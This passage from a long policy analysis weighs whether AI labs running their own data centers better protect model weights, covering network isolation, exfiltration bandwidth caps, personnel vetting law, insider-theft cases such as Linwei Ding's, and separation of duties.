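A lab that only wants to protect weights can probably accept imperfect shielding. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that air-gapping a data center is substantially cheaper if its designers tolerate a few kilobits a second of hidden leakage. MIRI was considering inspectors who check that a facility's owner is keeping an agreement, so its cost estimates may not apply to labs. But at 5 kilobits a second, even the compressed model would take more than three years to leak. A lab that also has to protect keys would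 need stricter shielding.

### RAND's design for running a finished model

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which RAND published in August 2026, applies isolation to data centers that answer queries. RAND's design divides the data center into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, and it uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing messages between them. RAND wants each part, down to its circuits, to have only the features it needs.

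*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a March 2026 talk, probably describes an earlier stage of this work. Comer and Young began with the steps of running an AI data center, removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary, and set rules for what remained. They came to see the data center as a factory and concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose facility brings limited benefit. Their version has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone can bring in. Its service has delays and interruptions.

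Those terms could work for an intelligence agency that wants a report analyzed by tomorrow, but not for a software company whose programmers expect an answer within seconds.

RAND's design is also unfinished. RAND considers the technologies proven but urges operators to start detailed design and prototyping. Nobody has yet shown that the complete system works, or how much slower and more expensive it would be than an ordinary data center. The design also covers only trained models, so a lab that wants to isolate a training run has to turn to the SL5 draft, where the hardest network questions are still open.

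### Serving customers and training across sites

Most labs make money by sending a model's answers to people outside the lab. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could still serve a model at all. The draft standard she later co-wrote mostly avoids the question. Its main use case is a lab whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, and which gains more from using them internally than from selling access.

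The more customers a lab serves, the more traffic a thief can hide stolen weights in. If each token takes up roughly four bytes and each customer receives 50 tokens a second, a 1-megabit link could serve about 600 customers at once. A million simultaneous customers would need 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic could take a terabyte in about six days, or a compressed copy in about nine hours.

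Text compresses much better than weights do, so a lab can lower the cap and still serve every customer. If compression made the answers ten times smaller, the same million customers would need 160 megabits a second, and stealing the weights would take nearly two months instead of six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the strongest models answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the customer. That would allow an extremely low cap, but customers might pay less for text written by a weaker model.

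A lab could also divide its customers among many enclaves, each with a low-bandwidth network link, so that a thief inside one enclave would have only a fraction of the total bandwidth. But every enclave holds a full copy of the weights, so putting enclaves in different buildings would increase the number of parties trusted with the weights, which the move to lab-controlled data centers was supposed to reduce.

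Training causes a harder conflict, because when a lab trains one model at several sites, the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. If each site sends a terabyte once a day, it needs an outgoing link of about 93 megabits a second, and a thief who controlled that link could take a model of that size in a day. Compression solves this problem for text but not for training updates, because a thief can compress the weights too.

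Thiergart and colleagues therefore require transfers above the cap to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this rule may make training across sites infeasible, and speculate that drives could deliver updates daily instead. They also ask whether any long-distance connection can be secure against the most capable nation-states, even if it passes through several encryption devices. Amazon spread its Project Rainier cluster over three US states, so a lab that wanted to train on a similar scale in one enclave would need an extraordinarily large site.

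### How remote access comes back

Even a lab that starts with an air gap may later have reasons to bridge it. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* observes that many air-gapped devices are not fully isolated in practice, because people need to exchange some data with them. An AI lab has to bring in training data, new code and firmware updates. A chip maker's engineers may also ask for a live connection when a fault stops the cluster, and the lab would have a strong reason to agree, since every hour of downtime leaves thousands of chips idle.

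The lab's own researchers also create pressure to loosen the isolation. Thiergart said in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to data centers in the desert. The SL5 draft deals with this by extending the isolated network to city offices, but each office then needs the same shielding and guards as the data center. A lab that finds this too expensive might let engineers log in from ordinary offices, which would give its site much the same remote access as a provider's.

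At its own site, the lab would approve these exceptions for itself. Thiergart and colleagues let a lab's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, but they are unsure how much assurance that gives compared with government approval.

### Could a provider build the same thing?

The SL5 draft's network design doesn't require the lab to employ the people who run the building. A provider could build a sealed site for a single customer, leave out its usual remote management and install the cap. It might do this better than a lab with no experience running data centers. The customer would also have a reason to inspect the provider's work, whereas a lab that runs its own site may have no outside inspector.

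Fortune (2026) reported that, under a 2024 deal, Palantir and AWS operated the secure platforms and cloud services that host AI for the US military. This shows that a large cloud provider will run a special environment for an important customer. It is weaker evidence that a provider would do so at the scale of a frontier training run, or would give up remote management.

Future hardware could make the building matter less. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them, with a minimal interface to the outside. It would work somewhat like a machine-sized weight enclave, and a lab could in principle put one in anybody's data center. But the module is still a proposal, so labs choosing sites now can't count on it.

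The main objection to a provider's sealed site is that the provider's staff would maintain the seal. Anyone who maintains the cap and the management network can also undo the isolation, so the lab would have to trust these staff as it trusts a provider's administrators today. The lab could station its own people at the site and require them to be present for any network change. With enough such conditions, the lab would control the site in practice, even though the provider still nominally ran it.

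Many labs may not need any of this yet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, and RAND thinks labs can put them in place within six to 12 months. A lab could hardly plan and build a large data center in that time, which fits RAND's earlier acceptance of cloud networks at SL3.

### How isolated labs' sites are today

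The announcements and press reports about Anthropic's sites in Texas, New York and Kentucky cover capacity, cost and partners, but don't describe how the networks will connect to the outside. So they aren't evidence that the company has used its control of a site to isolate it more strictly than a provider would.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic limits outgoing data on at least some of its systems. The paper appeared in November 2025, the same month Anthropic announced its first large program of data center sites, so those limits must have applied mainly to rented machines. If anything, this shows that a lab can get some of the benefit of network isolation while renting.

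The people planning these sites seem to know what strict isolation would involve. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among their contributors, though they note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. A lab couldn't prove that its network is strictly isolated by publishing an ordinary security certificate, since the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that common standards were not designed with AI training in mind.

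Labs can't postpone the decision for long. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that some protections are possible only if builders include them from the start. Anthropic's Kentucky campus is due to start opening in 2027, so if the company wants shielded halls or a management network that ends inside the building, the designers probably have to plan for them now.

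## Personnel vetting set by the lab

A cap on outgoing data slows a theft, but people still have to install the cap, guard the site and repair the servers. The second half of premise 3 is that a lab with its own site can choose these administrators, guards and technicians more carefully than a provider would. In the worked example, better vetting would lower each of these workers' chance of attempting a theft, so far set at 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as everyone else's. A lab can vet its own researchers wherever the machines are, so the premise depends on whether the lab gains more by controlling the other staff's vetting directly than by writing requirements into a provider's contract.

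### What vetting consists of

Before hiring someone, an employer checks identity documents, confirms past jobs and qualifications, searches court records and calls references. For a sensitive job, an investigator may also interview the candidate and people who know them, and ask about debts, foreign travel and foreign relatives. Debts and foreign ties don't imply disloyalty, but a person in debt may find a bribe more tempting, and a foreign government can threaten someone's family. A security analyst quoted in Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* pointed out that such ties can leave people open to exploitation even if they wish the company no harm.

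After hiring, the employer repeats some of the checks, monitors how people use its systems and asks them to report approaches from outsiders. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), a British government guide for industry, has separate standards for screening before vetting and for personnel security afterward. Screening can stop someone who applies in order to steal, but only later monitoring can catch someone who decides to steal after being hired.

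No employer can investigate everyone in depth. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that US federal agencies set the level of vetting for a position by how much damage a person in it could do. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends the same approach for AI labs. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face the closest scrutiny. A lab that adopts this scheme has to grade people by the access they could gain, because a data center technician with no permission to use the weights might look low-risk on an organization chart.

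### The five levels in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position at a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary corporate access to level 5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the US government's long questionnaire for security clearance applicants.

| Level | Checks before access | Duties and monitoring | Entry to protected rooms |
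|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and record checks | Secrecy agreement; periodic criminal checks and account audits | With an escort |
| 3 | As above, in more depth | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | With an escort |
| 4 | Also interviews with the candidate and references | Also reports travel; accepts two-person approval | With an escort |
| 5 | As level 4, in most depth | Also restrictions after leaving the job; intensive monitoring of system use | Without an escort, but never alone |

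The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if monitoring turned up a problem.

Only people at level 5 may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A level 5 employee must accompany everyone else, including level 4 colleagues and engineers from equipment makers, throughout their visit, and the lab logs what the visitors do.

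This rule increases the number of people with level 5, the most trusted status, although each of them has less opportunity to act alone. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks before holidays and sick leave. Each repair by an outside engineer also occupies an escort. A lab with thousands of servers to maintain would have to raise many of its technicians to level 5 or employ many escorts at that level.

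Thiergart and colleagues consider this system the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but they concede that private vetting is inherently limited. The first open question in their draft is whether such vetting can be good enough at SL5 without government involvement. They recommend two-person approval for operations on weights partly because they don't expect private vetting to catch a sophisticated spy. A lab at SL3, which mainly has to worry about criminals and disgruntled employees, can reasonably expect more from private vetting.

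### What US law lets a private employer do

Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report from an outside firm must first tell the candidate in writing and get written permission. Before rejecting the candidate because of the report, the employer must provide a copy. These rules cause little trouble for ordinary checks, since an honest applicant can correct a mistake and the employer can still turn a candidate down.

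Laws that let job candidates see their background checks can hinder counterintelligence. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, gives candidates the right to request a copy of an outside investigator's report on them. A spy who received such a report would learn what the company knew. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this right can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. A lab might avoid part of this problem by having its own investigators do more of the work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for roles monitoring its own staff.

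The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. An employer may ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific loss if it reasonably suspects that employee. The law exempts firms that supply guards to protect certain sites or proprietary information, so a lab's guard contractor might be able to test applicants whom the lab could not, unless state law forbids it.

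The ban on polygraph tests probably does labs little harm. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. Even with a generous estimate of the polygraph's accuracy, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people. At the same error rate, a lab that tested 300 site staff would fail about 48 innocent people, and most likely none of the 300 would be a spy. Questions about finances and foreign contacts have the same problem, because far more honest people than spies have debts or relatives abroad. An employer can use the answers to decide whom to look at more closely, but they are poor grounds for rejecting someone.

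Rejecting people by nationality is mostly illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also prohibits most employers from preferring US citizens over certain other groups, including refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab guarding a commercial model therefore can't normally advertise for "US citizens only", but it can ask every candidate for the same job about foreign contacts. Just Security cites arms-export rules under which certain companies screen for regular travel to particular countries, or for business ties or continuing contact with them, instead of excluding people for their nationality alone.

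A contact-based test can still fall most heavily on immigrants. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* reported in 2024 on worries that tighter screening would increase xenophobia at American technology companies. A lab that alienated foreign researchers would lose a great deal, since about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to July 2023 figures cited by Just Security. This matters less for a data center's technicians and guards, whom a lab can more easily recruit locally.

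The government can also change the rules suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release two of its models to any foreign person, including people in the United States. Anthropic cut off access to the models for its foreign employees and for customers worldwide until the department lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic could not have set a looser standard by running its own data center.

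State laws on criminal records vary more. California employers with five or more workers can't ask about convictions until they make a conditional offer, and must then consider how an offense relates to the job. New York generally forbids rejecting someone for a conviction unless it relates directly to the work or creates an unreasonable risk. A recent conviction for stealing trade secrets would justify rejection in either state, but an old drug offense probably would not. Texas restricts private employers much less. State laws also differ on monitoring after hiring. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which many secure doors use. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois among their unresolved questions.

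### Why a lab cannot issue clearances

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. Energy Department officials, for example, decide who is eligible under the department's order *Personnel Security* (2022), which also covers access to nuclear material. A company can take part only by agreement with the government. FISWG's *Standard Practice Procedures*, a template for defense contractors, begins with a security agreement between the company and the Defense Department. The company can then nominate employees who need classified information for their work, and the government investigates and decides.

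A commercial model's weights are not normally classified, so a lab has no classified work that would let it nominate the technician who repairs its servers for a government clearance. It can call its own top vetting tier a clearance, as the SL5 draft does, but that clearance reflects only the lab's judgment of its employee.

Vetting by a lab is weaker than federal vetting, even if the lab asks the same questions. Federal investigators can compare the answers with criminal, tax and intelligence records that a company can't see. Applicants also have more reason to tell the government the truth, because lying on its form is a federal crime, while someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job.

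Government help could make up part of the difference. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI, and listed help with personnel vetting as one possible form. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access, so a candidate couldn't learn the details by requesting the lab's report. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and includes personnel security in a proposed national program to protect AI systems.

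Such a partnership would strengthen vetting considerably but add little to the case for lab-controlled data centers. The memorandum does not limit help to companies that run their own data centers, so Amazon or Microsoft could ask for it too. They may be better able to use it, since they already handle classified work.

### Bad hires and people who change

An employer can complete every check and still not know whom it hired, as North Korea has repeatedly shown. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to more than eight years in prison for helping North Koreans work remotely for over 300 American companies under stolen identities. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed a similar case in 2024. It interviewed a software engineer four times by video, checked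 his references and ran a background check, which came back clean because he had stolen a real American's identity. The company caught him when his new laptop began loading malware.

AI labs face this threat too. Constantin reported that Anthropic, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, said people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to do so. A lab can make this method much harder to use by meeting every recruit in person, taking fingerprints where the law allows and handing over the work laptop in person. Data center technicians have to come to work each day, so someone in North Korea can't easily do that job under another person's name, but they could work as a remote administrator and might be able to read decrypted weights. For administrator jobs, in-person identity checks are therefore probably more useful than a longer questionnaire.

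In 2013, Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government agency that advised companies on security, published a study of more than 120 insider cases. In about three-quarters of them, the person saw an opportunity after starting the job and acted on their own initiative. Only about 6 percent had joined in order to abuse their position. If the same share applied to a lab, screening that stopped every infiltrator would reduce attempted thefts by only about 6 percent. Infiltrators could easily make up a larger share of the people who try to steal weights, because the study covered many kinds of misconduct, few of which involved anything as valuable as a frontier model. The study still suggests that a lab should put at least as much effort into watching current employees as into screening new ones.

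Edward Snowden is the best-known example of a vetted person who changed. He had held a clearance for years and passed a reinvestigation in 2011, though officials later criticized its quality, before he copied a vast number of files from the National Security Agency and gave some to journalists in 2013. His job as a contractor administering computer systems gave him much wider access than most analysts had. The NSA could vet people far more thoroughly than any AI lab can, but its director, Keith Alexander, responded by introducing a two-person rule to stop such administrators from acting alone and announcing plans to cut their number by about 90 percent.

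Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in 2023. Local police had refused him a gun permit over threatening remarks he made in high school, but he still received a top-secret clearance. Later, colleagues saw him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. The Air Force inspector general found that some members of his unit knew of several such incidents and withheld the full details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. People had already noticed the warning signs, so better monitoring software would not have solved this problem.

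Vetting may still be useful despite these failures. About four million Americans hold or are eligible for clearances. If 1 in 10,000 of them tried to steal secrets each year, as the worked example assumes for data center staff, there would be 400 attempts annually. Prosecutors usually bring only a few such cases a year. Nevo's 2 percent, taken as a yearly rate, would imply 80,000 attempts. Many thefts surely go undetected, and most cleared people handle nothing that a foreign state would pay much for, so the true rate at an AI lab could be well above the government's. But cleared people as a group appear far more reliable than Nevo's calculation assumed. These numbers don't show how much of that is due to vetting, because there is no unvetted group with clearances for comparison.

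A lab also can't assume that spies won't approach an honest employee. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI has trained staff with the story of a friendly stranger at a playground who turned out to be a spy. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that when federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a hidden recording device, a court filing described his regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. A duty to report foreign contacts is meant to reveal such approaches, but it works only if employees think the company will treat them fairly when they report. If a lab suspends access after every report, it will soon receive few reports.

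### What a lab can require from a provider

Governments have long paid private companies for vetted staff. AWS uses only US citizens on American soil to run its GovCloud regions, and it has separate regions for secret and top-secret work. A lab that rented servers in GovCloud could have them administered only by citizens, a restriction it normally couldn't impose when hiring for its own commercial site. But citizenship is a crude test of loyalty, and it doesn't guarantee skill, as Microsoft's escorts showed.

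A customer can also set requirements for particular jobs. A Defense Department checklist reproduced in ATO Pathways' *Industrial Security* covers the screening of contract guards at the department's sites. The Sandia National Laboratories' *Non-Possessing Subcontractor Security Requirements Plan* (2013) requires a subcontractor's managers to certify that their security officer has enough authority and resources to enforce the laboratory's rules. The US standards agency NIST suggests that companies developing a system give the customer a list of everyone authorized to work on it. Thiergart and colleagues adopt this control and would assign sensitivity levels to those outside developers too.

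A lab could ask a cloud provider for a similar list of the people who administer its cluster, and insist that each of them be vetted. The provider might refuse or charge a lot, because it normally saves money by having the same engineers look after many customers. A lab renting an entire campus is more likely to get the provider to agree than one renting a few hundred machines. But the lab would still depend on the provider to give it a complete list, and Microsoft's security plan for the Defense Department was incomplete.

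### What direct control adds

Setting the vetting standard is the lab's least distinctive power at its own site, because a large customer can write much the same standard into a contract with an outside data center. Direct control mostly lets the lab change the standard without negotiating each time.

Seeing the files matters more. A provider would normally tell a customer only that an employee had passed vetting, and privacy law and the employee's consent may limit what else it can share. Someone about to turn against an employer often gives several weak signs, such as a quarrel with a manager and unusual searches on the network. NIST notes that some kinds of insider crime often follow conflicts at work, which makes personnel records especially useful for deciding whom to watch. When a lab rents, the provider holds the personnel records and the logs of its administrators, while the lab holds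 the logs of its model. At its own site, the lab can give one team all of these records. This might have helped in a case like Teixeira's, where the people who noticed the signs kept them from security officials, but only if his colleagues had been willing to write them down.

The lab can also cut off its own employee immediately by canceling their badge and password. A contract can let the lab have a provider's technician removed from the site the same day. If the provider's engineer works remotely, the lab has to trust the provider to shut off every way into the cluster, and the lab may not know what those are.

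These advantages shrink when the lab hires contractors to run its site. If a guard works for a security firm and a technician works for Fluidstack, the lab can set the vetting standard and refuse either of them entry, but their employers still hold most of the files on them. The lab then relies largely on other companies' records, as it would if it were a customer in someone else's data center.

Control over vetting helps only if the lab uses it. Former OpenAI employees told NDTV that managers had cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, although the company replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders. If a data center were opening months late, whoever decides whether a technician can start before the checks are finished would face similar pressure. The SL5 draft allows such provisional access if the lab adds other safeguards.

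The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much vetting matters. If strict vetting and monitoring halve the chance that someone attempts a theft, applying them to the 300 staff at the lab's own site reduces the total yearly risk from 0.375 to 0.3 percent. If the lab instead keeps renting and persuades its provider to apply the same measures to the 200 people who administer software, the total falls from 0.475 to 0.375 percent. Moving to its own site still carries less risk, but the difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.075 percentage points.

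If contractual vetting were only half as effective because the provider kept the files to itself, renting would leave a risk of 0.425 percent, and the advantage of moving to a lab-controlled data center would grow to 0.125 percentage points. Vetting the lab's own 75 employees to the strict standard would reduce the risk by about 0.11 percentage points whether the lab rented or moved.

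## The insiders a lab must employ itself

When a lab takes over a site from a provider, someone still has to guard the building, replace failed parts and keep the software running. According to premise 4, the people who do this work for the lab add less risk than the provider's people did. Vetting can make each person less likely to attempt a theft, but whether the premise is true also depends on how many people the lab needs, what each can access, and whether the lab catches those who attempt one.

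### What each job gives access to

| Group | Path to the weights | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Let an accomplice in, or let someone leave with a drive | Entry rooms that admit one person at a time; cameras that another team watches |
| Hardware technicians | Remove a drive, or attach a device to a running server | Encrypted drives; a second person in the room |
| Facility engineers, who run the power and cooling | Enter the halls; no direct path to data | Escorts; a separate network for building systems |
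| Network administrators | Open a connection to the outside, or copy traffic between machines | Encrypted traffic; a second engineer's approval for every change |
| Systems administrators | Load altered software and read decrypted weights from memory | Signed software; a second approval; logs they can't edit |
| Security monitoring staff | Silence an alarm, or misuse monitoring tools that run on every machine | Alarms that reach two teams; different people to run the tools and read the results |

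The risk from monitoring staff is easy to overlook because their job is to catch other insiders. The program that collects logs from a server often has wide permissions on that server, and whoever controls the program may be able to run commands on all the servers at once. If a lab watches its systems administrators closely but leaves its monitoring staff unchecked, it has only shifted the risk from one group to the other.

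Facility engineers have the weakest path to the weights, since a cooling pump holds no data. They could still help a thief by causing an emergency. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes NIST's advice to consider the dangers of waiting for a second person's approval when public safety requires an immediate response. A lab therefore needs some way for people to act alone during a fire, and an insider might start a fire to be able to act alone.

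A lab can't shrink these groups much, because most of them work around the clock. Keeping one post filled at all times takes about five employees, so a site with eight guard posts needs about 40 guards. Thiergart and colleagues want a response to intrusion alarms within five minutes wherever protected material isn't locked away, so the guards have to be close by.

Round-the-clock shifts also set a minimum headcount for the jobs that pose more risk to the weights. If one systems administrator must always be on duty and another must approve each change, the lab needs about ten administrators, whether the site has a thousand servers or fifty thousand. A provider can share such a team among many customers, while a lab has to pay for the whole team.

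Ten is still far fewer than the provider's 200 software staff in the worked example. A lab serves only itself at its own site and may use only one or two kinds of chip, so it needs less software to manage the machines and fewer people to maintain that software. This is probably the best reason to believe premise 4. The premise becomes doubtful if each of the ten has to do work that a provider would divide among several specialists, because one disloyal administrator could then do much more.

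### Whose employees they are

One of the few public staffing figures is the roughly 800 permanent jobs that Anthropic announced with its Fluidstack program, along with 2,400 construction jobs. Fluidstack said the permanent jobs would pay nearly $144,000 a year on average, but neither company named the employer. The 800 permanent workers could work for Anthropic, Fluidstack, a landlord or a security firm, and whichever company employs them will hold their personnel files and be able to dismiss them.

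The average salary suggests that many of the 800 are skilled technicians and engineers, although a few highly paid managers could be raising it. The program started with sites in two states, so each site would have an average of at most about 400 people, close to the 300 in the worked example. If Anthropic ran the same model at every site, all 800 would count as insiders. At the example's rates, they would create a yearly risk of 0.4 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the provider's staff. The 0.4 percent estimate is probably too high, since some of the 800 may never go near a server.

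The lab would need these 800 site staff in addition to the researchers and engineers who work with the weights. According to Nevo, that group numbered in the hundreds even at careful labs. The site staff could therefore outnumber it, though a researcher who tried to steal the weights would still be much more likely to succeed than one of the site staff.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google runs its own data centers, so it already has the kind of control that proponents of the argument recommend. In March 2024, federal prosecutors charged one of its software engineers, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about those data centers. The US Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes in detail how he allegedly did it.

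Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its chips run AI work efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models it supports. On May 21, 2022, he began uploading this kind of material to a personal account. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

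By May 2023 the Google engineer had uploaded more than 500 files. Prosecutors later raised the count to more than 1,000. At trial they presented evidence that he had taken over 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Google had most of the safeguards a security specialist would suggest. It limited the documents to employees whose work related to them and logged certain transfers out of its network. It also combined badge records with login records to detect anyone who entered an office in one place while logging in from another. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China promoting a startup he had founded.

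Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second account. On December 8 he told a Google investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

Around December 29, Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the startup's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched its records of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI carried out a search on January 6, the day before his flight.

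A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

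Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

The charges concern designs for Google's chips, the software that assigns work to them, and a network card, but not model weights. The case is still relevant to premise 4 because Ding was an authorized employee of a company that controlled its own buildings and had no cloud provider. Removing a provider's staff wouldn't have stopped him.

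Google's failure to notice the copying of documents for 19 months doesn't show that someone could copy a frontier model undetected for as long, because documents are much smaller. Even if each of the first 500 files had been ten megabytes, they would have added up to only five gigabytes. A thief moving a one-terabyte model through the same laptop would have had to send 200 times as much.

Ding doesn't seem to have been a skilled thief. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless he meant that Ding was persistent but unsophisticated. If a clumsy thief could escape Google's attention for that long, a trained one working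 for an intelligence agency could probably do better.

Prosecutors said that Google had let only a subset of employees read the documents. Ding's lawyers argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway, but a company that runs its own data centers can evidently still face disputes over who has access to what, like the one between Habryka and Karnofsky.

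### Xuechen Li and the missing weight thefts

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal system in July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. It said it discovered the copying a little over two weeks later, while reviewing logs from its security software. In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to prevent harm while the case continued and didn't decide whether he had stolen anything.

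If xAI's account is right, it noticed Li's copying much sooner than Google noticed Ding's. One reason may be that Li was leaving for a competitor, and companies often check what departing employees have copied. Ding stayed at Google for more than a year and a half after his first upload, so Google had no such reason to check.

Neither case is a documented theft of frontier weights, and as of October 2026 no court or lab appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft by an insider. Such thefts may be rare because the files are so large. A lab might also fail to notice one, or notice it and keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. The public record is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often site staff would attempt a theft.

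The record shows that insiders can easily take a lab's technical know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND explains that a lab can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts consulted by RAND rated human routes to stealing that know-how, including weaknesses in staffing and procedures, as highly feasible at every level of attacker skill. The documents Ding took are an example of this kind of know-how.

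Running a site gives a lab more know-how of this kind to protect. Its engineers must document how the cluster works, which machines hold what and how the security systems connect. A technician who could never smuggle out a terabyte of weights might photograph a few pages of those documents and sell them to someone planning a larger theft. A cloud provider's engineers know how its data centers work, but they are less likely to know where a customer keeps its most valuable model.

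### When one company has both the keys and the building

Security specialists try to divide a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone, a principle called separation of duties. A lab that rents data center space gets some of this separation without planning it. The provider's technicians can physically open a server, but they don't have the lab's decryption keys and may not know which server holds the weights. The lab's researchers have access to the weights but can't enter the data center, so a theft that requires both kinds of access would need somebody from each company.

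At a lab-controlled site, both groups may work for the lab. This weakens the separation if the lab lets individuals collect both kinds of access, which can easily happen without anyone planning it. A systems administrator who lives near the site might get a badge for emergencies, or a technician might get a password to diagnose faults at night. The lab might also use one login system for its doors and servers, so a hacker who took over one administrator's account could open both.

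Suppose that 75 employees have keys, 300 have access to the hardware, and each has the worked example's 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing to steal in a given year. They can form 22,500 pairs with one person from each group. The chance that both members of a particular pair are willing is 1 in 100 million, so the chance that any willing pair exists is only about 0.02 percent. The two would also have to find each other without approaching a colleague who would report them.

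If the lab gives ten people both kinds of access, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 0.1 percent, more than four times as high, and that person needs no accomplice. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but an intelligence agency could recruit one person from each group, whether they worked for one company or two.

The objection is weaker for ordinary rented machines than it first appears, because an engineer who controls the host software may not need the lab's keys, and a researcher may not need to enter the building.

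Having staff work for separate employers matters more for sealed machines whose keys the lab holds. If the lab moves these machines to its own site, it employs both the people who run the key server and the people who could attach a device to a server. A modest loss of separation could cancel the 0.036 percentage point gain from such a move in the worked example.

### Separating the jobs again

A lab can restore much of the separation by dividing its own staff into two groups, one with badges for the server halls and one with passwords to administer the machines, and letting no one belong to both. The groups should have different managers, since a manager in charge of both could assign one person to do both jobs.

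Thiergart and colleagues want software to enforce their two-person rule for operations on weights, and at least one of the two must be a level 5 custodian. A lab might, for example, split a decryption key between two people so that neither can use it alone. Technical enforcement is better than a written rule because a manager can't waive it to save time when a cluster is down.

The two people could still plan a theft together. NIST suggests rotating approval partners so that an employee can't count on having the same one next week. Two people who had worked nights together for two years might trust each other enough to discuss a bribe. The second person also has to understand what the first is doing, and Microsoft's digital escorts often didn't.

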